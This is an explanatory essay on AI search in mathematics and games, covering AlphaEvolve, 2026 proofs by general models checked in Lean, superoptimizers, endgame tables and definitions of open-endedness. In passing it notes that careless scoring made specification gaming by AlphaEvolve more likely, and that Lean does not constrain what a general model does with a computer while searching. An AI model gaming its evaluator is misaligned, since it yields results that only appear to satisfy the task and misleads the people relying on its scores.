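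Matrix multiplication was one of AlphaEvolve's showcase problems, so success there is weak evidence of how often the system succeeds. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported the failures too.

AlphaEvolve can rewrite a file of several hundred lines, while FunSearch evolved a single function of at most about 20 lines. It needs thousands of attempts from the language model instead of millions, and its evaluator can run for hours. For most problems, each program AlphaEvolve wrote was a search method, and the evaluator gave it a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. One slow call to a language model could therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. Programs that explored widely tended to do well early in a run, while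 those that made fine adjustments tended to do well later.

AlphaEvolve matched the best-known answer on most of the 67 problems, improved on it in several, and fell short of it in others. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most. Georgiev and colleagues think experts could probably have made some of the improvements with conventional methods, given enough time.

One success concerned Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The team looked for small ones in a three-dimensional grid with a prime number *p* of points along each side, where lines wrap around the edges. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set of at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points. With *p* = 5, that is at most 53 of the 125 points. The two largest terms were already known, so AlphaEvolve improved only the part that follows them.

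Google's reasoning model Deep Think then proved the formula, and another system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. The proof for four dimensions was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

These problems suited AlphaEvolve because a single example can prove a result. A Kakeya set of 53 points proves that the smallest one has at most 53 points. Proving that no smaller set exists requires an argument about all possible sets, which an evaluator that scores examples cannot reward.

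### What expert advice changed

A related problem is to find small Nikodym sets. For every point in the grid, such a set must contain all the other points on some line through that point. In two dimensions, for grids whose side *q* is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q^1.5 of the q² points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only about q log q, which is far fewer on a large grid. The team then told it that q^1.5 was possible, without explaining how. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^1.5, and later matched the known result.

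In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve proposed a promising but very complicated set. Tao simplified the idea by hand and obtained a construction that beat both AlphaEvolve's and the previous record.

Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when a specialist in the problem was using it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues needed only a few hours for a typical setup, but writing a first version of a problem is easier than working out how it should be scored. Careless scoring also made specification gaming more likely.

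A stronger language model was not always worth its price. On one problem about functions, running the cheapest model many times was the most economical way to beat the published bound, and it cost a few dollars in total. Adding some calls to a weak model sometimes worked better than using strong models alone, perhaps because the suggestions were more varied. But the cheap model never found the most elaborate Nikodym sets. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same type, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

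Restricting the generator's input also helped in some cases. When the team wanted a formula for grids of every size, it got more general programs by giving AlphaEvolve earlier solutions for small sizes only.

Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve was good at finding results already within reach of current mathematics, but probably unsuited to problems that need a deep new insight.

### General models and whole proofs

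In *FunSearch*, a set of slides from June 2026, Omar Fawzi explains why the FunSearch team didn't simply ask a language model for the answer: "we do not trust it". Lean removes much of that difficulty, because nobody has to trust the author of a proof that Lean accepts. But Lean doesn't score partial proofs, so it guides the generator less than FunSearch's evaluator did. The generator has to pick out the promising unfinished ideas itself, and by autumn 2026 general models could do this well enough to settle famous problems.

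One of these was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each met when at least one of three variables has the value specified for it. Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced the hypothesis in 1999. It was that other algorithms might be faster, but all would need at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed *c* above zero.

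Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an algorithm, found by OpenAI's model, whose running time is at most about 2^(*Cn* log log *n* / √(log *n*)) for some constant *C*. Because log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, the running time eventually falls below 2^(*cn*) for every fixed *c* > 0, which the Exponential Time Hypothesis had ruled out. Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed this hypothesis, and they no longer support their conclusions.

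However, the fraction shrinks so slowly that the algorithm is useless in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm simply tries every assignment unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, in the same month. Human researchers then found simpler arguments. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted theirs within days, and Cook (2026) described another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

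OpenAI announced its refutation together with a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in ordinary space of every dimension. That conjecture says, roughly, that a set containing a needle in every direction cannot be too small. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. AlphaEvolve had worked on a finite version of the Kakeya problem and found slightly smaller examples. The general model proved a limit that applies to every example, a kind of result that AlphaEvolve's kind of evaluator could not have scored.

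The polynomial Hirsch conjecture concerns how many edges you must follow to get from one corner of a flat-sided shape to another. On a cube, you need at most three, which equals the number of faces minus the number of dimensions, 6 − 3. Warren Hirsch proposed in 1957 that no such shape needs more edges than this formula gives. According to Huiberts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Francisco Santos disproved that in 2010 with a shape that needs about 5% more. The question then became whether the number of edges needed is always below some polynomial in the numbers of faces and dimensions, such as the square of the number of faces.

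Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls leading a public online collaboration in 2010 that did not settle the conjecture. In November 2026 OpenAI released a disproof by its model, which had constructed shapes whose longest trips eventually exceed any polynomial.

### Matrix multiplication again

General models also changed what people know about multiplying very large matrices. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power of *n* that the number of operations needed to multiply two *n*×*n* matrices can approach as *n* grows. Strassen's method showed that ω is at most 2.81. The records for 4×4 matrices barely improve this bound, since 48 multiplications give an exponent of about 2.79. Researchers had used other methods to lower the bound to 2.371339 and then to 2.371177.

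In autumn 2026 OpenAI's model lowered the upper bound on ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, to 2.258 and then to 9/4, or 2.25. The total drop is about 750 times the size of the previous improvement. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that human researchers soon extended the first proof from complex numbers to every field, meaning every number system with division. It also reports that OpenAI proved in November that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. Many specialists had expected ω to be 2.

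The October proof showed that fast methods exist but did not construct one. Pass (2026) constructed them explicitly in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, using only whole-number arithmetic. Like Strassen's, Pass's methods multiply two grids of blocks using fewer block products than usual, then do the same inside each block. AlphaTensor also searched for methods of this form, one multiplication at a time. But Pass's methods need grids so large that no search could list the multiplications individually. A proof can describe them all at once, as FunSearch's short programs did for large sets.

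The new theory gives almost no information about small matrices. OpenAI's lower bound for size *n* is n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which shows only that the 4×4 case needs at least 12. Narrow searches are still the natural way to look for 4×4 methods that need fewer than 47 or 48 multiplications.

The value of ω and the failure of the Exponential Time Hypothesis were major surprises to experts. The Hirsch result was less surprising because specialists had disagreed about which way it would go. The methods may be less surprising than the conclusions. When an OpenAI model settled an Erdős problem earlier in 2026, experts told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*) that the model's tools were familiar but had not been used there before. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggested that people had probably made little progress because they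 believed the conjecture was true. An AI model can spend time on an answer that experts consider unlikely.

### What Lean checked and what people did

Lean verifies that a proof is correct for the statement written in Lean, but someone still has to confirm that this statement matches the announced result. OpenAI's Lean proof about 3-SAT has a slightly weaker time bound than its paper, though the bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Szeider read the formal statement and found it to be a correct version of the intended result. The Lean theorem about ω leaves out division, which the paper allows. Maier notes that this makes little difference, because Strassen showed in 1973 that removing divisions doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields.

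Anthropic also used AI models to compare the Lean proof with the printed one, according to its paper, which is quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). The assurance that the two versions match depends on those models, although Lean's check of the formal proof does not.

A generator that usually fails and sometimes makes mistakes is still very useful if a reliable test picks out its correct proofs. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, only some of them with Lean proofs. In the README, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), it warned that some of the others "could have issues", and it later withdrew three unformalised manuscripts in algebraic geometry because of a sign error. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) points out that the model had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was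 given.

Some theorems are awkward to put through that test. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a short proof that relies on a computer being able to do a few simple operations on strings of digits in a reasonable time. This step is so obvious that the proof's author had never mentioned it, but proving it in Lean takes a great deal of work because the proof has to describe the computer in detail. The difficulty may not last, since OpenAI had released a Lean proof of one of the results that prompted the post before the post appeared.

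It is harder to establish how much people steered the models. Anthropic reports that its model found the core of the 3-SAT algorithm with no human input. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI has not disclosed the instructions, the computing time or the extent of human guidance for the Hirsch disproof. People certainly posed these problems, often decades earlier, and so chose what would count as success.

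### Which bound mattered?

Surprising and reliable results don't seem to require a narrow searcher. The general models answered much larger questions than AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve did, and Lean made the answers reliable. This is good evidence for confining the test and leaving the searcher free.

The comparison isn't controlled, because the general models are newer than AlphaTensor and probably used far more computing power, and nobody has given a narrow system the same resources and the same problems. A narrow searcher also has advantages over a broad one. Its search space may be small enough to rule out every alternative, as Ullrich and Hack did for sorting four numbers, and it can work without a language model, as the random walk on matrix methods does.

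For safety, a narrow test is no substitute for a narrow searcher. AlphaZero could only choose moves. Lean checks proofs but doesn't limit what a general model does with a computer while searching for one.

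## Why do a few fixed rules hold so many surprises, and when do they run out?

The rules of a formal domain already determine everything that can be found in it. Lean accepts a theorem only if it follows from the axioms, and the rules of chess determine the result of every position when both sides play perfectly. Discoveries can still be surprising because working out what the rules imply takes time, and people have done only a tiny part of that work. The surprises run out for good when someone has worked out everything, but more often they stop earlier because the search method can't go any further.

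### Knowing the rules but not what follows from them

Philosophers call this puzzle the problem of logical omniscience. Formal theories of knowledge often assume that people who know certain facts also know everything that follows from them. Jaakko Hintikka identified the problem in 1962, according to *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026). In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that someone can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win.

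Aaronson borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591 by calculating (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1,600 − 9. Far fewer can name the prime factors of 1,591, even though they are the same two numbers, 43 and 37. Aaronson suggests that knowing something often means having a method that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. People can have a fast method for multiplying and none for factoring. Similarly, the rules of Go let a player quickly tell whether a move is legal, but not whether it is good.

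Some consequences follow so directly from the rules that missing them is just an oversight. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* says a theory shouldn't assume people make more deductions than their time and attention allow, but should assume they make those we can reasonably expect. By that standard, AlphaDev's shortcut was a real surprise, because even specialists had missed it.

### How large the spaces are

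One source of surprise is size. The last column of this table shows how long it would take to list every item at a billion per second.

| Domain | What the number counts | Size | Time to list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Positions that can arise | 5,478 | 5 millionths of a second |
| Connect Four | Positions | 10¹⁴ | 28 hours |
| Checkers | Positions | 5 × 10²⁰ | 16,000 years |
| Go | Legal positions | 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ | 7 × 10¹⁵³ years |
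| Cap sets in eight dimensions | Subsets of the grid | 2⁶⁵⁶¹, or about 10¹⁹⁷⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁹⁵⁸ years |

Each of the 361 points on a Go board can be empty, black or white, which gives 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or about 1.74 × 10¹⁷² (MathWorld). A position is legal only if every connected group of stones touches an empty point. On a two-by-two board, this rules out 24 of the 81 arrangements: the 16 full boards and eight others where a stone sits between two enemy stones. In January 2016 John Tromp finished computing the exact number of legal positions on the full board. They make up about 1.2% of the arrangements, based on figures in Tromp and Farnebäck's *Combinatorics of Go* (2016).

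There are far more possible games than positions. The two-by-two board has only 57 legal positions, but Tromp and Farnebäck report that it allows 386,356,909,593 different games. The rules forbid repeating a position, but a game can pass through the positions in a vast number of orders.

In the cap set problem, each of the 6,561 points can be included or left out, which gives 2⁶⁵⁶¹ possible sets. Romera-Paredes and colleagues give a much smaller estimate of 3¹⁶⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁶³. That is close to the number of ways to choose 500 points, roughly the size of the record sets. Both numbers are too large for anyone to list all the sets.

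A large space of possibilities holds surprises only where nobody has found a shortcut through it. A list of 100 numbers has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orderings, but a computer can sort it instantly. Aaronson gives the example of fitting 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with at most one in each. People see immediately that this is impossible, but the logic solvers of 2011, given the same problem as a formula, would have tried one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps.

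### Easy to check but hard to find

Fixed rules can also hold surprises because an answer can be much easier to check than to find. A cap set contains no three points on a line, and any two points determine the third point on their line. A program can therefore check FunSearch's 512-point set by computing the third point for each of its 130,816 pairs and confirming that it isn't in the set. This takes a fraction of a second, but very few of FunSearch's runs found such a set.

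Computer scientists study the gap between finding a solution and checking one through two classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Nobody knows whether P and NP are the same. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption about how hard it is to find solutions, has also been neither proved nor disproved.

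Good moves in Go are hard to check as well as hard to find, because proving a win requires an answer to every possible reply. Tromp and Farnebäck cite a 1983 result by J. M. Robson about Go on boards of any size, under the basic rule against immediate recapture. It implies, without relying on any unproved assumption, that no method can always work out the winner in polynomial time. Unlike a new cap set, AlphaGo's move 37 did not come with its own proof. The evidence for it is that strong players and programs eventually rated it a good move and that AlphaGo won.

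### Places where people had stopped looking

People also miss things they could easily find, because habit or a reasonable rule of thumb leads them to look elsewhere. Go players knew about the early 3-3 invasion but avoided it for good reasons. Mathematicians who searched for large cap sets before FunSearch considered only certain kinds of set, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues note that this may have excluded better ones. Such restrictions make a huge search manageable, but people easily forget that the restrictions were their own choice.

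A program that tries everything can expose these omissions without learning or creativity. In 1987 Henry Massalin of Columbia University built one that looked for the shortest list of processor instructions to do a given job. It tried every list of one instruction, then every list of two, and so on, using a chosen subset of the processor's instructions (Massalin, *Superoptimizer*, 1987).

One job was to return −1 for a negative number, 0 for zero and 1 for a positive number. Most programmers would compare the number with zero and jump to different parts of the program depending on the result. On the Motorola 68020 processor this typically took eight instructions, or six for a clever programmer. The superoptimizer found a program with four instructions and no comparisons or jumps.

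It uses the carry, a binary digit that the processor sets when an addition or subtraction runs past the end of a register. In the table, *x* is the input and *y* is a second register, whose starting value doesn't matter.

| Instruction | x = −5 | x = 0 | x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double x, which sets the carry to 1 if x was negative | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 0 |
| Subtract y and the carry from y | y = −1 | y = 0 | y = 0 |
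| Negate the doubled x, which sets the carry to 1 unless x was 0 | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 1 |
| Add y and the carry to y | y = −1 | y = 0 | y = 1 |

Another job was to convert a two-digit number, stored with one digit in each half of a byte, to ordinary binary. The processor reads 47 stored this way as 16 × 4 + 7, or 71. The obvious method is to separate the digits, multiply the first by ten and add the second. The superoptimizer's program isolates the 16 × 4, or 64, divides it by 8 to get 8, and subtracts that 8 from 71 three times, which leaves 47.

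Massalin's program tries every instruction sequence up to a given length, so its results have little to do with luck, although Cox (2008), in a blog post also called *Superoptimizer*, says that it works by "sheer dumb luck". The difficult part was testing candidates quickly. The first version compared programs by logical analysis, tested about 40 a second and could only find programs of up to three instructions. The later version ran each candidate on a few inputs, beginning with −1000, 0 and 456 for the sign program, and tested 50,000 a second. Massalin checked the programs that passed by hand and had not yet found an incorrect one.

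The same few tricks recurred in the programs the search found. For example, the first two instructions of the sign program also appear in a program that removes a minus sign. These tricks gave Massalin a better understanding of how arithmetic and logical instructions fit together, which he considered one of the most interesting results, perhaps more interesting than the programs themselves. As with FunSearch's symmetry, a person recognised what the search's examples had in common.

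In 1992, Granlund and Kenner noted in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler* that hardly anyone had mentioned superoptimization since Massalin's paper. They aimed to remove branches, which was also the main source of AlphaDev's speedups in the C++ library 30 years later.

### Complete tables of chess endings

Chess programmers have used exhaustive computation to check expert opinion that was more than a century old. An endgame table gives the result of every position with a particular set of pieces. A computer builds the table by working backwards:

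1. It lists all the positions and marks as lost those where the player to move is in checkmate.
2. It marks a position as won if the player to move can reach one that is lost for the opponent.
3. It marks a position as lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

When a capture leaves fewer pieces on the board, the computer looks up the result in a smaller table it has already completed. The method applies the rules of chess without any judgement about what makes a position good.

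In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz described a defensive position in which a king and knight seemed able to hold out against a king and two bishops. Chess theorists considered the ending a draw if the defender could reach that position. In 1983 Ken Thompson's endgame table proved that the bishops generally win, as Müller and Haworth recount in *Rook versus Bishop* (2013). It can take the bishops 66 moves to capture the knight.

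Under the usual rules, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, so some of these wins don't count in a real game. In 1988 the international chess federation raised the limit to 75 moves for this ending and a few others, but restored the old limit in 1992.

Tables have also overturned players' assumption that a queen and two pawns would beat a lone queen when the pawns are on the two rightmost columns from White's side. John Nunn pointed out in 2005 that this ending is usually a draw if the defending king is well placed.

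These cases are exceptions. Müller and Haworth write that the verdict on a major endgame position very seldom changes. Generations of players had judged most endings correctly without computers, and the tables corrected a small number of their judgments.

### Solved games

A game can be solved to three degrees, which Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) distinguish in *Checkers Is Solved*:

- In an ultra-weakly solved game, people know the result of perfect play but not how to achieve it. Large boards of Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides, are an example. The first player can always win, but nobody knows the winning strategy.
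- In a weakly solved game, people also have a strategy that achieves the result from the starting position.
- In a strongly solved game, they know the result of every position that can arise.

Checkers is weakly solved, and perfect play leads to a draw. The project to solve it began in 1989 and used dozens of computers for most of the next 18 years. The researchers worked backwards to compute the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They also searched forwards from the opening until they reached these known positions.

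The proof involved roughly 10¹⁴ positions, or about one in five million of the game's possible positions. To prove that a player can avoid losing, the researchers needed only one good answer to each of the opponent's moves. If each player always has ten possible moves, a full search 20 moves deep covers 10²⁰ lines of play. Checking only one answer to each opposing move reduces this to about 10¹⁰ in the best case.

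Schaeffer and colleagues write that the checkers result, a draw, was "not a surprise", since grandmasters had expected it for decades. They compared the main lines of play with published human analysis and found no errors in the computer's results and only unimportant ones in the human analysis. Although checkers has a large search space, a very long search confirmed what experts already believed about the biggest question.

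The solution guarantees at least a draw from the start, but it doesn't necessarily show how to win after the opponent makes a mistake. Most positions with more than ten pieces still have no proven result.

### A finished table that nobody has read

Even a complete table can keep producing surprises, because someone has to look up the right position. One example is an ending from a 1989 game between Sergei Tiviakov and Korsunsky, with a rook against a bishop and two pawns on each side. Chess theory treated the position as a fortress, a defence that the stronger side cannot break. The endgame expert Karsten Müller had described it this way many times, including in 2007.

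In 2012 Jonathan Hawkins pointed out that the rook's side can win. One method is to exchange a pair of pawns, although this normally helps the defender. The exchange leaves six pieces, counting the kings and pawns, and complete tables for six-piece positions had existed since about 2005. In one line, mate then takes another 73 moves with best play. Müller and Haworth report that even the chess programs of 2013 did not find the plan without the tables.

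Tables for all seven-piece chess endings are now complete and cover more than 400 trillion positions. The eight-piece tables would cover about 38 quadrillion, and programmers were still working on them in 2026. The longest known win, counted in moves before a decisive capture or mate, rose from 243 moves with six pieces to 517 with seven. The longest found so far with eight is 584, compared with the thousand or so that another doubling would have given, but researchers have searched only part of the space.

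### Records that stop moving

Only a complete enumeration or a proof can show for certain that a domain is exhausted. Ullrich and Hack, for example, listed every shortest program for sorting three items, so there is nothing more to find under those rules. A search that finds no improvement is much weaker evidence.

AlphaDev failed to shorten the program for four items, and FunSearch failed to improve the cap set record in nine dimensions. The two failures looked alike at the time. Ullrich and Hack later proved that no shorter four-item program exists, but Holden found a nine-dimensional cap set with 22 more points than the old record.

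A search can also exhaust the answers that can be written in one form while better ones exist in another. Longer admissible sets were adding less and less to the bound on cap set growth when Lu raised it much further, using building blocks that the older method excluded. The slowing gains were a sign that the admissible set method was nearing its limit, but they were little evidence about cap sets in general.

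Exhaustive searches usually run out of time first. Each instruction added to a program's length multiplies the number of possible programs by the number of instructions available. Massalin's superoptimizer took several hours to reach programs of 12 instructions, using a restricted instruction set. A later version from the free-software project GNU had a practical limit of about five instructions on most processors. Its longest result had seven instructions and took several weeks.

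### What makes a domain rich

A confined search is likely to succeed in a domain that has a large space of possibilities and a fast, exact evaluator that gives higher scores for partial progress. Cap sets meet all of these conditions. A program can check a set quickly, and a set with 500 points scores higher than one with 490, so the scores show whether the search is improving.

A large space and a perfect test are little help if nearly right answers get no partial credit. A lock with a ten-digit code has ten billion combinations, and anyone can check a guess by trying the handle. But a code with nine correct digits fails just as a wholly wrong one does, so the only method is to try codes one by one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues give the contrasting example of a logic puzzle with many conditions, where a search can score each answer by how many conditions it meets rather than only checking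 whether it meets them all.

How much partial credit matters depends on the generator. Massalin's superoptimizer needed only a pass or fail result because it tried everything, but trying everything limited it to very short programs. General AI models can also do without partial credit when they write proofs for Lean, probably because they can recognise promising ideas themselves.

Massalin's superoptimizer also shows how the lack of a fast, reliable test limits a search. Some programs use pointers, which are numbers that refer to places in memory. A pointer can refer to any place, so a full test has to account for the whole memory. This made Massalin's logical analysis impossible even for a tiny computer with 256 bytes. The quicker method of running programs on sample inputs gave inconclusive results.

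The choice of rules also matters. Massalin tried some of the same jobs on another processor, the Western Electric WE32000, and every program was longer than its Motorola version. The WE32000 had no add-with-carry instruction, which the sign program had used in its last step on the Motorola.

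## Were these searches open-ended?

Whether these searches were open-ended depends on the definition. Under a 2024 definition, AlphaGo was open-ended because it kept surprising experts who could still learn from it. In the older usage, an open-ended search has no fixed objective, so AlphaZero, AlphaDev and FunSearch do not qualify.

### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer. A system produces a series of artifacts, such as research papers or versions of a game-playing program. The observer studies the early ones and tries to predict the later ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if the series meets two conditions:

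- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Here t is the number of artifacts the observer has seen, and t′ is a larger number. The artifact to predict is at position T in the series, and T′ is a later position. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E is the average over any randomness in the system. Novelty therefore means that, for an observer who stops watching, there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict. Learnability means that watching for longer always improves the predictions.

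In this made-up example, the losses rise along each row, as novelty requires, and fall down each column, as learnability requires:

| Artifacts seen | Loss on the 10th | Loss on the 20th | Loss on the 30th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 9 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

A television showing random noise fails the test for open-endedness. Suppose each dot is equally likely to be black or white, but a viewer at first expects 90% of them to be white. If the loss is −log₂ of the probability the viewer gave to the colour that appeared, it initially averages 1.74 bits per dot. It falls to 1 bit as the viewer learns that the colours are equally common, and can't fall any further. Later dots are never harder to predict than earlier ones, so there is no novelty.

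Suppose someone keeps switching the television to channels with unrelated random patterns. Each switch can surprise the viewer, but the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one, so the series isn't learnable.

### AlphaGo's successive versions

Hughes and colleagues treat the policies AlphaGo produced during training as its artifacts. A policy is a way of choosing a move in any position. AlphaGo's policies came to include winning moves that professionals would almost never have played. People could learn from these policies, yet later ones could beat even a player who had studied the earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues conclude that AlphaGo was both novel and learnable for people.

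They argue this but didn't test it by asking professionals to predict each version in turn. They cite the study by Shin and colleagues as evidence that people learn from AlphaGo, but it doesn't show that each version made the next one easier to predict.

Whether AlphaZero counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. Someone who already knew perfect play, and judged each version by its results against perfect play, would find nothing novel in AlphaZero. An average player would find it novel earlier in training than an expert would, but would stop being able to learn from it sooner. A system can also pass the test without having explored the whole game. Researchers have found strategies that beat programs modelled on AlphaZero and are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

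Hughes and colleagues call AlphaGo open-ended but narrow. They think people find its results novel and learnable largely because people invented Go. The rules of the game also make the search manageable. Self-play of this kind can't by itself produce science or technology that combines insights from different fields.

They also list FunSearch among existing open-ended systems, but don't show how it meets the definition. A single search for cap sets probably wouldn't meet it for long, since its score can't exceed the size of the largest cap set. AlphaDev's search for a shorter program to sort three items likewise couldn't improve further once it reached the minimum length.

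### Open-ended for about a month

Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended, with a time horizon τ, if it meets both conditions only for an observer who watches until time τ. They call it infinitely open-ended if it meets them however long the observer watches.

Their example of a finite case is AdA, an agent that DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) describes in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. AdA acts in a simulated three-dimensional environment, where each task combines a world (a layout of terrain and objects) with a game (a goal and rules about what objects do). One rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with new objects when the two come close together. The team combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games to get 25 billion tasks.

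Most of these tasks would have been too easy or too hard to teach AdA anything, so the training program sampled tasks, estimated how much better AdA could have done on each, and kept those with the most room for improvement. The selected tasks became more complex as AdA improved. After training, AdA got better at unfamiliar tasks over several tries about as quickly as people did.

Hughes and colleagues say that AdA's novelty began to level off after about a month of training, which they attribute to the limited variety of tasks and the size of its neural network. Experiments with AdA support this explanation, since agents did better with 25 billion tasks than with 200 million, and larger networks did better than smaller ones. But the experiments measured scores rather than how predictable people found AdA's new abilities, so the month is only a rough estimate.

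AdA did not run out of tasks in its main training run. Each attempt took at least 75 steps, so the run's 100 billion steps allowed at most 1.3 billion attempts, about a twentieth of the number of tasks. AdA could probably learn much the same thing from many of the tasks. In one test, people worked out how to use one object as a tool to move another, but AdA did not. Such situations were extremely rare in its training world.

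### How much useful information is there to find?

A system can keep producing novel and learnable things without getting better at anything. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, therefore propose a different test. They study bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, without knowing in advance how good each action is. They define the information needed to reach an average reward of ρ as

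B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) for which E[r(A)] ≥ ρ

Here θ is the unknown facts about the problem, A is the chosen action and r(A) is its average reward. I(θ; A) measures how much A depends on θ, and is zero if the agent chooses without any information about θ. A problem is open-ended if some agent can keep reaching rewards that require more information, at a rate that doesn't fall to zero.

Zhu and Van Roy prove that a problem with a finite number of actions is never open-ended, because identifying one of *N* actions takes at most log₂ *N* bits of information. If each set of points in the eight-dimensional grid counts as an action, the cap set problem has 2⁶⁵⁶¹ actions and a limit of 6,561 bits. For the lists of 20 instructions that might sort four numbers, the limit is about 123 bits. Go also has a limit, but a complete strategy must specify a move for every legal position, so the limit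 is too large for any search to approach.

They also construct an open-ended problem that amounts to an endless row of switches, each of which adds a fixed but unknown amount to the reward when turned on. The amounts average −1, with a standard deviation of 1, so about 16% of the switches are worth turning on, and there are always more of these to find. The agent can turn on any finite number of switches and sees only the total reward, with some random error.

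The rules of this problem take a few sentences to state, and the objective never changes. So by this definition, a search can be open-ended even if its rules and objective are fixed, but not if its list of actions is finite. Most people, however, would not call finding one more good switch innovation.

### Search without an objective

Some researchers who use the term in the older sense require more than the absence of a fixed objective. Stanley, Lehman and Soros argue in *Open-endedness* (2017) that the highest level of open-endedness requires a system to generate new problems as well as new solutions. In evolution, for example, trees were a new way to survive and reproduce, and they also made giraffes possible.

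AlphaZero, AlphaDev and FunSearch generated only solutions, so in this usage they were directed searches. The two usages are easy to mix up. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) adopts the 2024 definition but also says that open-ended AI explores without an explicit goal. But AlphaGo, which Hughes and colleagues count as open-ended, had the explicit goal of winning.

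The older usage doesn't exclude formal domains, however. Stanley and colleagues themselves ask whether an open-ended system could start from a mathematician's axioms and keep producing interesting and surprising proofs.

The case against objectives rests partly on an experiment with simulated robots in a maze. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved neural networks to steer the robots. In the ordinary search, robots scored higher the closer they finished to the exit. This score was misleading in the harder maze, where some dead ends came close to the exit and the correct route at first led away from it.

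The other version, called novelty search, ignored the exit and rewarded robots for finishing where few had finished before. A robot's score was the average distance from its final position, *x*, to the *k* nearest final positions of other robots, μ₁ to μₖ:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

| | Hard maze | Hard maze with two outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for finishing near the exit | 3 of 40 runs succeeded | 2 of 100 |
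| Reward for novelty | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |

Rewarding robots for progress towards the exit of the hard maze worked no better than choosing them at random, which solved it in four runs out of 40. Novelty search had no objective, but it depended on a closed boundary to find anything useful. When the robots could leave the maze, novelty search was nearly useless, because they could wander off in endless new directions without learning to get round a wall. When the maze was enclosed, they soon ran out of easy ways to be different.

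In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman extend the argument to science, education and art. Ambitious discoveries depend on "stepping stones", earlier discoveries that often look nothing like the final result. A review of the book gives the example of someone setting out to build a computer a thousand years ago, who would probably not have begun by studying vacuum tubes, although early computers needed them.

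Woolley (2012) tested the idea on pictures that people had bred with an evolutionary program by repeatedly choosing images they liked. The program can produce these pictures, but a search that targets one of them may still fail because the images that lead to it often don't resemble it.

### AlphaZero had an objective and still surprised people

AlphaZero was trained only to win and still made surprising discoveries, so a fixed objective doesn't always prevent them. Most critics of objectives don't claim otherwise. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) says that objectives can be useful.

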